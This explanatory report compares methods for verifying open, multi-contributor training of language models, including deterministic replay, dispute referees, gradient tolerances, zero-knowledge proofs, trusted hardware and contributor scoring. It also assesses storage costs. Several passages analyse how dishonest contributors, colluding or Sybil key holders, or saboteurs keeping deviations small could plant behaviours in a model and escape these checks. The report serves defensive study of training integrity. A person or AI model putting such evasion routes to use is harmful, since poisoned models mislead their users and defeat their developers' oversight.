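Gensyn's software library, RepOps, avoids the rounding log by making every GPU perform its additions in the same order. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a sum of products:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik}B_{kj}$$

The entries don't depend on each other, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once in any order. Within each entry, RepOps adds the products one after another, from $k=1$ to $K$. It also replaces functions such as the exponential, which different GPUs may calculate differently.

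This leaves some of the GPU's processors idle. Gensyn measured the extra time compared with ordinary PyTorch in the same 32-bit precision:

| Model | Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
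| Llama, 8 billion weights | LoRA fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by keeping the model's original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. The T4, a graphics card with little memory, took nearly five times as long as usual on the 1-billion-weight Llama, so volunteers with modest hardware would be slowed the most.

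RepOps currently supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. Developers mostly train large models in 16-bit formats, which are faster, so the slowdown compared with normal practice would be greater than the table suggests. Extending RepOps to those formats may be difficult, because fewer GPUs follow the arithmetic standard for 16-bit numbers than for 32-bit ones. A model with 10 billion weights, like the one in the invented run, also needs several GPUs per contributor, and Gensyn has not yet dealt with the order in which those GPUs combine their results.

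Determinism adds much less overhead if everyone uses the same chip. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for training a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, using a deterministic version of each operation. Most of the delay came from computing gradients for attention, the part of the model that relates words to each other. That operation took 23% to 82% longer, depending on text length. Splitting single layers across GPUs is harder, because the deterministic settings for combining the parts reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

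Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs on the same type of GPU even without their method, so an organizer could replay each contributor's work on the GPU type named in the log entry. Contributors would need only the same software version and deterministic settings, not 64-bit arithmetic or RepOps. But the organizer would have to own or rent every type of GPU in the run, which becomes impractical if volunteers bring dozens of types.

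### Settling a dispute with a referee

RepOps is part of Verde, Gensyn's system for clients who can't replay training themselves. The client gives the same job to at least two trainers. If they return the same hash, the client accepts the result. If not, a referee finds out which trainer made the error. The client can be the referee, because refereeing takes little computation.

The search begins by locating the training step at which the two runs first differ. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-weight model takes about 15 seconds, so the trainers do this at only $N$ points in the run. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and both trainers then repeat the interval before it with $N$ new points. For a run of 8,000 steps and $N = 20$, three rounds are enough, with intervals of 400 steps, then 20, then one. Each trainer has to repeat at most a fraction

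$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \cdots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

of the training, or about 5% for $N = 20$. With $N = 100$ it would be about 1%, but the trainers would have to store five times as many checkpoints.

One step of a large model is still too much work for the referee, so the trainers break it into single operations, such as one matrix multiplication. For each operation they send a hash covering its type, its inputs and its outputs. The referee looks for the first operation on which they disagree:

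- If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the client's specification of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee asks where it came from. An honest trainer can use a Merkle tree to prove that the input was in the last agreed checkpoint, or point to the earlier operation that produced it.
- If they agree on the inputs and disagree on the output, the referee performs the operation itself.

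Gensyn estimates that this takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The trainers can't change what they reported between the two stages, because each checkpoint's hash is the Merkle root of all the operations in the step that produced it.

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest. If every trainer is dishonest, the client accepts a wrong result, and if they all agree on the same wrong answer, no dispute begins. The guarantee also requires at least twice the computation of a single run. With the overhead of RepOps, two trainers on A100s would together use 3.3 times the GPU time of one ordinary 32-bit run of the 1-billion-weight Llama.

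In the hypothetical run of 30 contributors, a second contributor would have to repeat every update, so each round would yield 15 different updates instead of 30. If one person secretly held ten of the 30 keys and the organizer paired contributors at random, that person would check their own updates 9 times out of 29, or 31% of the time. Both members of a pair would also have to commit to their results before seeing each other's, or one could copy the other's hash without doing the work.

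Contributors also keep optimizer state between rounds, so a new partner would have to download it before repeating a round. For a model of 10 billion weights, AdamW's running averages take up about 80 GB in 32-bit format. Keeping the same pairs throughout the run would avoid the download, but colluders whose keys were paired could then cheat in every round.

### A measured tolerance instead of exact replay

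Su, Yao and colleagues, who designed *OVIG*, accept that different GPUs give different results and try to make the tolerance safer. A customer hires an outside provider to fine-tune a model, and a committee checks part of the work:

1. Before training, the customer replays a short honest run on several types of GPU, measures how much the gradients differ, and multiplies the differences by three to set the limits.
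2. The provider trains the model, saves its state every $s$ steps and publishes a Merkle root of the saved states.
3. A public random number, which nobody could know beforehand, selects the intervals to check.
4. Each committee member replays the selected intervals from their saved starting states.
5. At the end of each interval, the member computes the gradient of one batch twice, using its own final weights and then the provider's.
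6. The member ranks the differences between the two gradients by size and compares them with the limits at 23 percentiles. The committee decides by majority.

The original proof-of-learning scheme compares weights using a single distance. Su and colleagues argue that this distance can stay small even when a few weights deviate greatly, and that common training operations, such as limiting the size of an update, can make cheating harder to detect in the weights than in the gradients. In their tests, a weight-distance check became easier to fool as the intervals grew longer, while the gradient check still rejected every attack at 2,000 steps.

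They calibrated the limits on nine types of Nvidia GPU and one from AMD. Even without the safety factor of three, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. When limits measured on one dataset were applied to another, they rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals, even with the safety factor. The check caught providers who dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, lowered the precision or altered the data.

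The reported overhead is 14.3% for a modeled run of 1 million steps, in which the provider trains 24.9 million weights of the language model Qwen3-4B and five committee members check 5% of the intervals. This excludes the initial calibration. A provider who cheats in one interval still has a 95% chance of escaping, so *OVIG* relies on a deposit that the provider loses if caught. Honest work pays better than cheating if the deposit $L$ satisfies

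$$L > \frac{S + (1-p)V}{p-f} - R,$$

where $S$ is the cost that cheating saves, $V$ the private value of getting away with it, $p$ the chance of detection, $f$ the chance that an honest provider fails the audit, and $R$ the payment for the job.

Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about $493 for their example. That may deter a provider who wants to save on computing, but a saboteur may have much more to gain. If a successful manipulation is worth $1 million, with $p = 5\%$ and $f = 0.5\%$, the formula gives a deposit of about $21 million, which few volunteers could afford.

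*OVIG* is more practical for mixed hardware than exact replay, but the evidence for its security is weaker. It is not designed to catch attacks on the optimizer state or deviations that leave no visible trace in the gradients. Its designers wrote most of the attacks it withstood, as Jia and colleagues had done for the 2021 scheme.

### Proof without replay

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. To apply one to training, the trainer rewrites the computation as a very large system of equations whose unknowns include the data, the gradients and the intermediate weights. A cryptographic procedure turns a solution to these equations into a short proof, which anyone can check in well under a second without repeating the training or seeing the data.

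In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the trainer publishes a hash $h_0$ of the starting weights, a description $\Pi$ of the training program, and a commitment $c_{\mathcal{D}}$ to the dataset. The proof shows that some sequence of batches from the committed dataset, processed exactly as $\Pi$ prescribes, leads from $h_0$ to the hash $h_T$ of the final weights. The trainer proves each step separately, linking each step's starting hash to the previous step's final hash, then repeatedly combines the proofs until only one remains.

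Unlike a spot check, a cryptographic proof covers every step, so it is much better evidence that no undeclared example entered the training. The verifier doesn't have to trust an auditor, a committee or the trainer. But like a replay, the proof doesn't show whether the declared data are harmless.

The calculation in the proof also differs from the one a GPU normally performs. These proofs use whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the order of addition doesn't affect sums. The trainer must convert the model's weights into whole numbers and approximate functions such as the exponential. Because this introduces errors, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* accepts any weight that falls within a small interval. The check therefore still has a tolerance, although it is narrow and applies to each weight separately.

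Proving that a training run was done correctly takes far more computation than the run itself. Gensyn estimates that proofs in general require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program they verify. Srivastava and colleagues say a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues needs 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights, while Gensyn gives about 15 minutes for the same system. Srivastava and colleagues' own method took 6 seconds for a similar step.

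Proofs have reached larger models by covering only LoRA fine-tuning. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so the proof has to cover far fewer weight updates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, a system that proves one LoRA step on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds on an A100. The invented run trains all its weights and has 3 million steps. Proving that many steps at VeriLoRA's speed would take one A100 about 24 years.

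*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* claims 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step on texts of 2,048 tokens, with a final proof of 4 to 6 MB that takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. Its account of the experiments doesn't name the base model, its size or the particular proof system. Readers can't compare these times with VeriLoRA's without that information, so the times are weak evidence of progress.

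### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs could work for the largest models if they covered only random samples of the computation. During training, the developer would publish hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step. An auditor would later pick a step, one of these results and some random entries from it. The developer would repeat the step on its own GPUs and prove that the chosen entries follow from the committed inputs. The proof would follow the GPU's actual floating-point rules, including rounding, and would keep the model's design secret.

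With 4,605 random entries, the auditor would almost certainly notice if at least 1% of the entries were wrong, since the chance of missing them all is

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}.$$

A more selective change could easily escape detection. If only one entry in a million were wrong, the same sample would reveal the error about 0.5% of the time, even if the auditor had picked the right step. The method is therefore better suited to its main purpose, enforcing limits on total computation, than to finding small manipulations.

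Almost all of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures are projections. They estimate that a developer training a model with 405 billion weights would need 2% to 10% more computation, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Only the overhead of determinism is based on measurement, from a model with 7 billion weights. They estimate the overhead of hashing at 0.5% to 1.5%, but it was 1.6% to 3.3% in their test version.

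They list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient computation for a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has demonstrated. This seems to conflict with their survey, where they credit an earlier system, zkDL, with proving training for tens of millions of weights. They may mean a proof that follows real floating-point arithmetic.

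The design is also a poor fit for an open run. It requires devices in the data center that record the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened. The current version doesn't cover training spread across several data centers or across volunteers' homes.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash, along with the program's output, using a key stored in the chip. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer knows that a genuine chip ran that program. If the program also hashes its training data, the signed statement can cover the data as well.

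Attestation avoids both replay and the enormous amount of computation that cryptographic proofs require, though running in the protected area slows training somewhat. Srivastava and colleagues point out that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. This is a particular problem in an open run, where the contributors own the chips.

Many volunteers also lack suitable hardware. Nvidia's first GPU with this protection was the H100, a data-center chip, so none of the three GPU types in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments has it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make such chips, which complicates international verification, and that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to deploy.

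### Comparing the methods

For volunteers with mixed hardware, the practical choice today is between exact replay, which is slower for everyone, and a measured tolerance for numerical differences, which may still have undiscovered weaknesses. The overheads in the table come from different models and baselines, so they show only rough magnitudes.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Whom or what one must trust | Cost | Usable with mixed hardware? |
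|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues | The replayed steps lead exactly to the logged weights | At least one honest auditor, who sees the data and weights | Trainer 1.2–1.4 times and auditor 1.3–1.7 times a possibly slow baseline, plus a large log | Yes, tested on three Nvidia types |
| Deterministic replay on the same GPU type | The replayed steps lead exactly to the logged weights | The verifier, who sees the data and weights | 1.6–8.2% on eight H100s, plus the replay | Only if the verifier has every type |
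| Verde with RepOps, from Gensyn | The accepted result is correct if one trainer was honest | At least one honest trainer per job | 1.7–4.7 times the usual 32-bit time, for each of at least two trainers | Yes, but only single GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic |
| *OVIG* | Gradients in the replayed intervals lie within measured limits | An honest committee majority, honest calibration and providers who fear losing their deposit | 14.3% in a modeled fine-tuning run | Yes, calibrated on ten types |
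| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | All steps followed the declared program on the committed data, within the allowed approximations | The cryptography and the proof software | From about 17 seconds to 22 minutes per step in reported tests | In principle, but too slow for large runs |
| Sampled proofs proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | The sampled operations were correct | The cryptography and the devices recording network traffic | 2–10%, projected | No, designed for a single data center |
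| Attestation by trusted hardware | A genuine chip ran a certain program | The manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack by its owner | Some slowdown, plus suitable chips | Only for volunteers who have such chips |

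## What open training runs record about their contributors

Prime Intellect and Covenant AI, which organized some of the largest open runs so far, used checks that needed less compute instead of replaying contributors' training steps or asking for cryptographic proofs of them. These checks were meant to keep the runs going and to ensure that contributors were paid only for useful work. The resulting records contain much less than contributor 17's log entry.

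### Models trained in one place

A developer who trains a model on its own machines needs to record only the checkpoints, data order and settings. EleutherAI published the data order for Pythia. LLM360, another open project, released numbered checkpoints of K2, a model with 65 billion weights. Lidin and colleagues used checkpoint 360 as a comparison for Covenant-72B. If a tester traces a behavior in such a model to a batch, they can identify the documents in that batch, and only one organization ran the training.

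Reinforcement learning makes even a central log harder to keep. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that installs new weights while the model is still writing, so different versions of the model may write parts of the same answer. To allow replay, a log would have to record which version wrote each part. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on up to 512 H200 GPUs. The report's abstract mentions no outside contributors, although the two earlier models in the series relied on them.

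### Five runs with outside contributors

In INTELLECT-1, on which the invented run's size is based, each contributor trained a full copy of the model, and the machines averaged their updates among themselves. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), outside workers instead generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, called rollouts, while a trusted cluster did the training. The workers still did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster.

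*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-weight model, from updates that anyone could submit. Its checking system, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. Much of the same team later used Gauntlet for Covenant-72B. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a reinforcement learning system on Bittensor in which paid workers generate rollouts and a central machine trains a 1.5-billion-weight model.

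Where the table has "not established", the answer may lie in a project's code or with its operators.

| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Templar-1B | Covenant-72B | grail-v0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Approved providers | Anyone with compatible hardware | Anyone | Anyone, but with at least eight B200 GPUs expected | Anyone |
| How data is assigned | In shards; record per contributor not established | By a seed made from the worker's address, the step and the number of submissions | A unique subset per contributor and round; extra data allowed | A subset per contributor, which may overlap with others | A prompt assigned to each worker |
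| Individual submissions stored? | No, only the average survives | Yes, rollout files in remote storage | Yes, in the contributor's own storage account | Yes, in the contributor's own storage account | Yes, in the worker's own storage account |
| Link to an identity | Not established | Signed upload link and ledger address | Access key to the account, posted on the blockchain | Account location, visible to all participants | Identity registered on the blockchain |
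| How long kept | Updates not kept; intermediate checkpoints published | Rollouts not established; relay servers keep five checkpoints | Not established | Updates not established; intermediate checkpoints published | Not established |
| What is checked | Whether machines respond | Model used, choice of problems, endings, format | Timing, format, synchronization, effect on the loss | As in Templar-1B | Model used, token probabilities, prompts, rewards |
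| Mainly built to catch | Crashed machines | Cheaper models, hand-picked problems, answers cut short | Idle, copied, duplicate and faulty work | As in Templar-1B | Cheaper models and altered text |

Lidin and colleagues report that Psyche Consilience, a run to train a 40-billion-parameter model on Nous Research's Psyche network, also admits only approved participants.

In the two Gauntlet runs, contributors upload their updates to their own cloud storage accounts, which everyone in the run can read. The designers point out that this makes updates easy to track and gives them reliable timestamps. Anyone could therefore have archived the updates during the run. Afterwards, the contributor still controls the account and can delete or replace the files. Publishing a hash of each update on the blockchain would expose a later replacement.

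INTELLECT-2's upload links are "signed" in a different sense from contributor 17's log entry. The server issues a signed link to let a worker write a file to a certain place. The link is evidence that the organizer expected a file from that worker, but it is not the worker's signature on the content.

A verifier can check a rollout only against the weights that produced it. The relay servers that distributed INTELLECT-2's weights kept the last five versions. In one of the two main experiments, a step took about 22 minutes, so the servers deleted each version after roughly two hours. After that, a check would depend on whether the training cluster had kept a copy.

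### How Gauntlet scores an update

Lidin and colleagues consider proof-of-learning too narrow for a paid run, because contributors may improve on the prescribed training, for example by using more data. In Gauntlet, a participant called the validator therefore judges the result of the training instead of repeating it:

1. Each round ends with a short period for uploads. The validator penalizes contributors whose update is early, late, missing or in the wrong format.
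2. Contributors also send two weights from each block of their copy of the model. In Templar-1B, every weight moved up or down by exactly the learning rate in each round. The validator divides the average difference from its own copy by the learning rate to estimate how many updates the contributor has missed, and penalizes a result above three.
3. For a few randomly chosen contributors, the validator takes a small step in the direction of the update and measures how far the loss falls.
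4. It makes this measurement on the text assigned to the contributor and on random text.
5. It ranks these contributors by their results on the random text and adjusts a long-term rating, much as chess federations do, because the results of a single round are very noisy.

In the notation of the invented run, the measurement in step 3 is

$$\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta_t, D) - L(\theta_t + \beta\Delta, D)$$

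where $\Delta$ is the update, $D$ the sample of text, and $\beta$ a factor that keeps the step small. The comparison in step 4 feeds a running score $\mu$ for each contributor:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}(\Delta, D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an update lowers the loss by 0.010 on the assigned text and 0.007 on random text. The sign is +1, and ten such evaluations in a row raise $\mu$ from 0 to 0.65. An update copied from another contributor generally helps no more on the copier's assigned text than on random text, so the signs vary and $\mu$ stays near zero. Each failed check in steps 1 and 2 multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75.

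The final score is $\mu$ times the rating. Templar-1B gave equal weight to the updates from the 15 highest-scoring contributors and used no others. A log must therefore list the contributors selected in each round. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates per round, and the validator selected an average of 16.9.

In simulations, a contributor who trained on 800,000 tokens per round earned a higher rating than one who trained on 400,000, and a contributor who paused for three rounds fell behind. These tests are good evidence that Gauntlet detects lazy and faulty work, but none of the contributors tried to plant a behavior in the model.

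The loss test also covers only some updates. Templar-1B's validators could evaluate five contributors per round, but each round averaged updates from 15, so at least two-thirds of the updates that entered the model were not tested individually. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behavior may escape the scoring, and that a single bad update can enter the model before its contributor's score falls. To limit the damage, they scaled all updates to the same length before averaging.

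Gauntlet provides little evidence about which data a contributor used. Contributors could adapt the training script, and the organizers could not measure how much text each contributor processed. The organizers estimate the total for Templar-1B at between 100 and 200 billion tokens. A verifier could not replay such a run without much more detailed records from the contributors.

### How TOPLOC checks generated text

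A worker who generates rollouts could save money by using a smaller model than the organizer requested. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) detects this from hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally for each token. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the last layer produces 4,096 numbers per token.

After every 32 tokens, the worker records the 128 largest of these numbers. Rounding differences between GPUs mostly affect the small ones. When the researchers recomputed the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers, 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers kept the same exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its scale.

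Storing 128 positions and values directly would take 768 bytes. The worker instead stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. For example, the points (1, 3) and (2, 5) lie on the line $2x + 1$, so the two coefficients 2 and 1 can replace the four coordinates. With 128 points, the record takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the full hidden states would need.

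The validator runs the text through its own copy of the model. Generating text takes one pass through the model per token, but the validator already has all the tokens and needs only one pass, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generating. It compares its numbers with those from the polynomial. In 16-bit arithmetic, it accepts the record if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the remaining digits are close enough on average. In the experiments, honest work passed on every tested combination of hardware and software, and the check detected every change of model, prompt or precision.

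This evidence shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A worker could generate text with a small model and then run the large model over it. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also check the probability the large model assigns to each token, since text from a different model contains more improbable tokens. They check that each answer either reaches the maximum length or ends with an end marker that the model gave a probability above 10%, because workers could save compute by ending answers early. They also recompute the seed that assigns problems, so workers cannot pick easy ones.

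Templar Research found in its own deployment that some workers passed a hidden-state check with text that the expected model had not written in full. It added a similar test of token probabilities. Its hidden-state check uses only 4 bytes per token and tests 16 positions. A forger who guesses has a chance of about 201 in 121,921 at each position, and therefore an overall chance of

$$\left(\frac{201}{121{,}921}\right)^{16} \approx 3 \times 10^{-45}.$$

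This assumes that all possible values are equally likely. They probably cluster around zero, because each is a sum of many positive and negative terms, but guessing would be hopeless even if the chance of being right at each position were ten times higher.

The timing of the check matters more. grail-v0 divides training into windows of about six minutes, and the trainer uses the rollouts from one window during the next, while validators are still checking them. A worker that fails the check is banned for about two hours, but by then the model may already have learned from its rollouts. Templar Research reports that one window of bad rollouts did not destabilize training, but this does not rule out subtler effects. A useful log of such a run would therefore have to include the rejected rollouts too. INTELLECT-2's trainer, by contrast, read only accepted files, though the validators checked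 only random samples of what workers submitted.

Even a complete set of rollouts includes some that the trainer never used. Both systems discard problems on which every attempt got the same score, because they provide no training signal, and grail-v0 receives three to four times as many rollouts as its trainer can use. An investigator would need the trainer's record of which rollouts it used to identify the ones that changed the model.

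### Where the link between contributor and weights is lost

In INTELLECT-1, only the contributor who computed an update held all of it. The machines formed a ring and split their updates into as many pieces as there were machines. For each piece, one machine sent its values to its neighbor, which added its own and passed the sum on. Suppose three contributors have the values 2, 5 and −1 for one weight. The first machine sends 2, the second sends 7, and the third computes the total of 6, which gives an average of 2. The third machine cannot determine whether the 7 came from 2 + 5 or 4 + 3. With 14 machines, a neighbor receives only one fourteenth of a contributor's update before other values are added to it.

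The published checkpoints of INTELLECT-1 contain only the combined result of the machines' updates. If every machine had saved the sums it received and sent, an investigator could have recovered the individual updates by subtraction, at least approximately, but would have had to trust the contributors' records. Each machine sent a signal every two seconds to show that it was still running, and the software dropped any machine that was silent for six seconds. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no check on what an update contained.

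Secure aggregation is designed to hide individual updates. Developers use it in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model on private data. Suppose two contributors have the updates 2 and 5 and agree on a secret random number, 40. One adds it and submits 42, and the other subtracts it and submits −35. The organizer gets the correct total of 7 but learns neither update. Contributors can still sign what they submit, so the record can show which key submitted each number. But an investigator would need the secret number to recover the original update, and a guilty contributor has good reason to discard it.

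When a model is too large for one contributor's machine, a pipeline can split it so that each participant holds only a few layers. Participants pass intermediate results, called activations, forward through the layers and gradients backward. Each participant changes only its own layers, but the changes depend on what the others send. False activations from the machine with the first layers can therefore distort the weights on an honest participant's machine further along.

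Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, address this problem for Pluralis Research, which develops such pipelines. They place trusted verifier machines between the stages of the pipeline. Each verifier keeps a running average $m_t$ of the activations it sees:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the mean of what the machines in one stage sent at step $t$. It does the same for gradients. If a machine's signal is unusually far from the running average by any of four measures, the verifier records a violation and tells later stages to attribute the resulting anomalies to this machine. Five violations lead to a ban, though 100 clean steps in a row cancel one. A deviation 100 times larger than the limit leads to a ban at once.

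SENTINEL thus provides some of the attribution otherwise lost in a pipeline. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested it on models with up to 4 billion weights and on up to 176 machines. They assume that all workers are honest during a warm-up period, that fewer than half the machines in each stage are malicious, and that honest workers hold the first and last layers. The attacks they consider, such as sending random values or flipping signs, are meant to disrupt training. SENTINEL caught the most damaging attacks most reliably and sometimes missed weaker ones. A participant who wants to plant one behavior but otherwise wants training to succeed has good reason to keep deviations small.

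In one version of these pipelines, the software sends each batch to whichever machines are free, so the log would also need to record each batch's route. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider checkpoint-based verification, such as Gensyn's dispute protocol, ineffective against the attacks they study.

The organizer also changes the model between the open phase and release, and a log of contributors' updates would not cover those changes. Covenant AI fine-tuned its model alone on about 14.8 billion tokens after the open phase. INTELLECT-1 went through 16 fine-tuning runs, eight runs on preference data, and 16 merges of candidate models.

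### Keys, deposits and reputations

These runs usually identify contributors by the cryptographic keys they control. Bittensor's white paper, as quoted in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), says participants "can exist globally and anonymously", and Templar-1B required no identification. INTELLECT-1 admitted only approved providers, but its acknowledgments list most contributors by online handles rather than real names.

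A deposit gives the holder of a key something to lose, but it doesn't identify the holder. INTELLECT-2 "slashed" workers whose files failed the checks, meaning that they lost money, and then removed them. Validators on Bittensor also have to put tokens at risk.

Reputation limits what a new key can do. Gauntlet's ratings take many rounds to build, and the average excludes contributions from anyone with a low score. But a saboteur can earn a good rating by training honestly for a while, and can escape a bad one by registering a new key.

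One person can also hold many keys, which is known as a Sybil attack. Gauntlet and grail-v0 discourage this by paying strong contributors disproportionately more. If someone splits their hardware evenly among ten identities, each might get a tenth of the original score. Gauntlet squares the scores, so the ten together would count for a tenth as much as one identity with all the hardware, ignoring adjustments for other participants' scores. grail-v0 raises scores to the fourth power, which reduces their combined share to a thousandth.

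This works well against people who want to earn more, but a saboteur may not care about the pay. Templar-1B also gave all 15 selected contributors equal weight in the average, so anyone with enough hardware to get five identities selected would have controlled a third of it. Validators may also be dishonest. *PoGO* (2025), a proposal for a rival system, notes that groups on Bittensor could collude to inflate each other's scores. In Templar-1B, the validator with the largest deposit supplied the checkpoints and the list of selected contributors, so the record of whose updates counted depended mainly on that validator.

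Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities in the Covenant-72B run and call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can change owners during the run. But one person could also hold several identities, which would make the true number smaller, so the count is not a bound in either direction. A log that lists only identity numbers could also attribute an update to a later owner, so it should include the key behind each number at the time of the update.

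Covenant AI has since left Bittensor. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*, its founder, Sam Dare, accuses a Bittensor co-founder of controlling a network that supposedly belongs to nobody. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that a new team had taken over Covenant's part of the network, renamed it Teutonic and announced a trillion-weight training run for May. The old identities and scores remain on the blockchain, but Covenant-72B's individual updates still exist only if contributors kept them in their storage accounts or someone kept copies.

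## The cost of archiving the log

People can investigate an open run years later only if someone has paid to keep the necessary files. The signed log entries take up almost no space, but the weights, optimizer states, updates and training data whose hashes they record can fill thousands of terabytes.

### The storage formula

Jia and colleagues calculate the size of a proof-of-learning log as

$$\frac{E \cdot S}{k}\,|W| + |D|$$

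where $E \cdot S/k$ is the number of checkpoints, $|W|$ the size of one checkpoint and $|D|$ the size of the dataset. The dataset counts only if the prover keeps it private until the verifier asks for particular batches, because the prover then has to hold a copy ready.

Their ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, or 1.1 MB at four bytes each. Saving them after each of the 78,000 steps takes 84 GB. That falls to 7 GB if they are saved every 12 steps and 0.2 GB if saved once per epoch. The CIFAR-10 images add about 0.15 GB.

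Fewer checkpoints save space but make every replay longer and less accurate, so the verifier has to accept a larger tolerance. They also make errors harder to locate. With one checkpoint per epoch, a failed replay shows only that something went wrong somewhere in 390 steps.

Jia and colleagues also halve the storage by saving each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, which they say adds very little error. This works only if the verifier allows a tolerance, because an exact replay of 32-bit training has to start from the full 32-bit weights.

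### A worked archive

The hypothetical run has 10 billion weights. In 32-bit format, each weight takes four bytes and AdamW's two running averages take another eight, so a checkpoint takes 120 GB. Over 1,000 rounds, saving a checkpoint every round takes 120 TB, and saving one every ten rounds takes 12 TB. These totals include only one optimizer state, as in a run by a single organization.

The 30,000 updates take up 300 TB at one byte per weight, or 3 TB if contributors compress them a hundredfold further. Archiving the updates makes most checkpoints of the shared weights unnecessary, because anyone can start from the initial weights and add each round's average update. The individual updates can't be recovered from the checkpoints, since the shared weights reflect only the sum of each round's 30 updates.

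Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists hourly rates that come to about $0.020 per gigabyte per month for standard storage and $0.0012 for archive storage. The table applies these rates to the invented run, on the assumption that each local step reads 300,000 tokens, stored at four bytes each.

| Stored item | Size | Standard storage, per year | Archive class, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash for every local step | 96 MB | under $1 | under $1 |
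| All updates, compressed a hundredfold | 3 TB | $670 | $40 |
| Training text, 900 billion tokens | 3.6 TB | $800 | $50 |
| A checkpoint every ten rounds | 12 TB | $2,700 | $160 |
| A checkpoint every round | 120 TB | $26,800 | $1,600 |
| All updates, one byte per weight | 300 TB | $67,100 | $4,000 |
| Every contributor's optimizer state, every round | 2,400 TB | $536,000 | $32,200 |

Keeping the uncompressed updates in standard storage for a year would cost nearly as much as the training itself, which would take 37,500 GPU-hours and cost $75,000. The training estimate assumes the usual six operations per weight per token and an H100 GPU that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

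Downloading the data can cost more than storing it. Google Cloud charges $0.12 per gigabyte for the first terabyte downloaded over the internet each month, falling to $0.08 after the tenth. Downloading all 300 TB once would cost about $22,700, which is more than five years of archive storage would cost, and the colder storage classes add retrieval fees. Downloading only the data needed to replay a single entry costs much less. The starting weights, optimizer state and update for contributor 17's round 412 total 130 GB, which costs about $15 to download.

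Investigators can avoid much of this cost by working in the same cloud region as the data. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, moving files from storage to another AWS service in the same region is free. Cloudflare's *R2 pricing* lists no transfer fee and charges of $0.015 per gigabyte per month for standard storage, or roughly $50,000 a year for the uncompressed updates. R2 may be cheaper for an archive that people read often, but the cheapest storage class is a better fit for one that may never be opened.

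### Optimizer states that contributors keep

The largest item in the table is the optimizer state that contributors carry from round to round. Each state takes 80 GB, and replaying a contributor's round requires the state for that contributor and round. If contributors also carry over the part of each update that they did not send, as in Covenant-72B, each has another 40 GB of private state at four bytes per weight. Saving that every round adds 1,200 TB.

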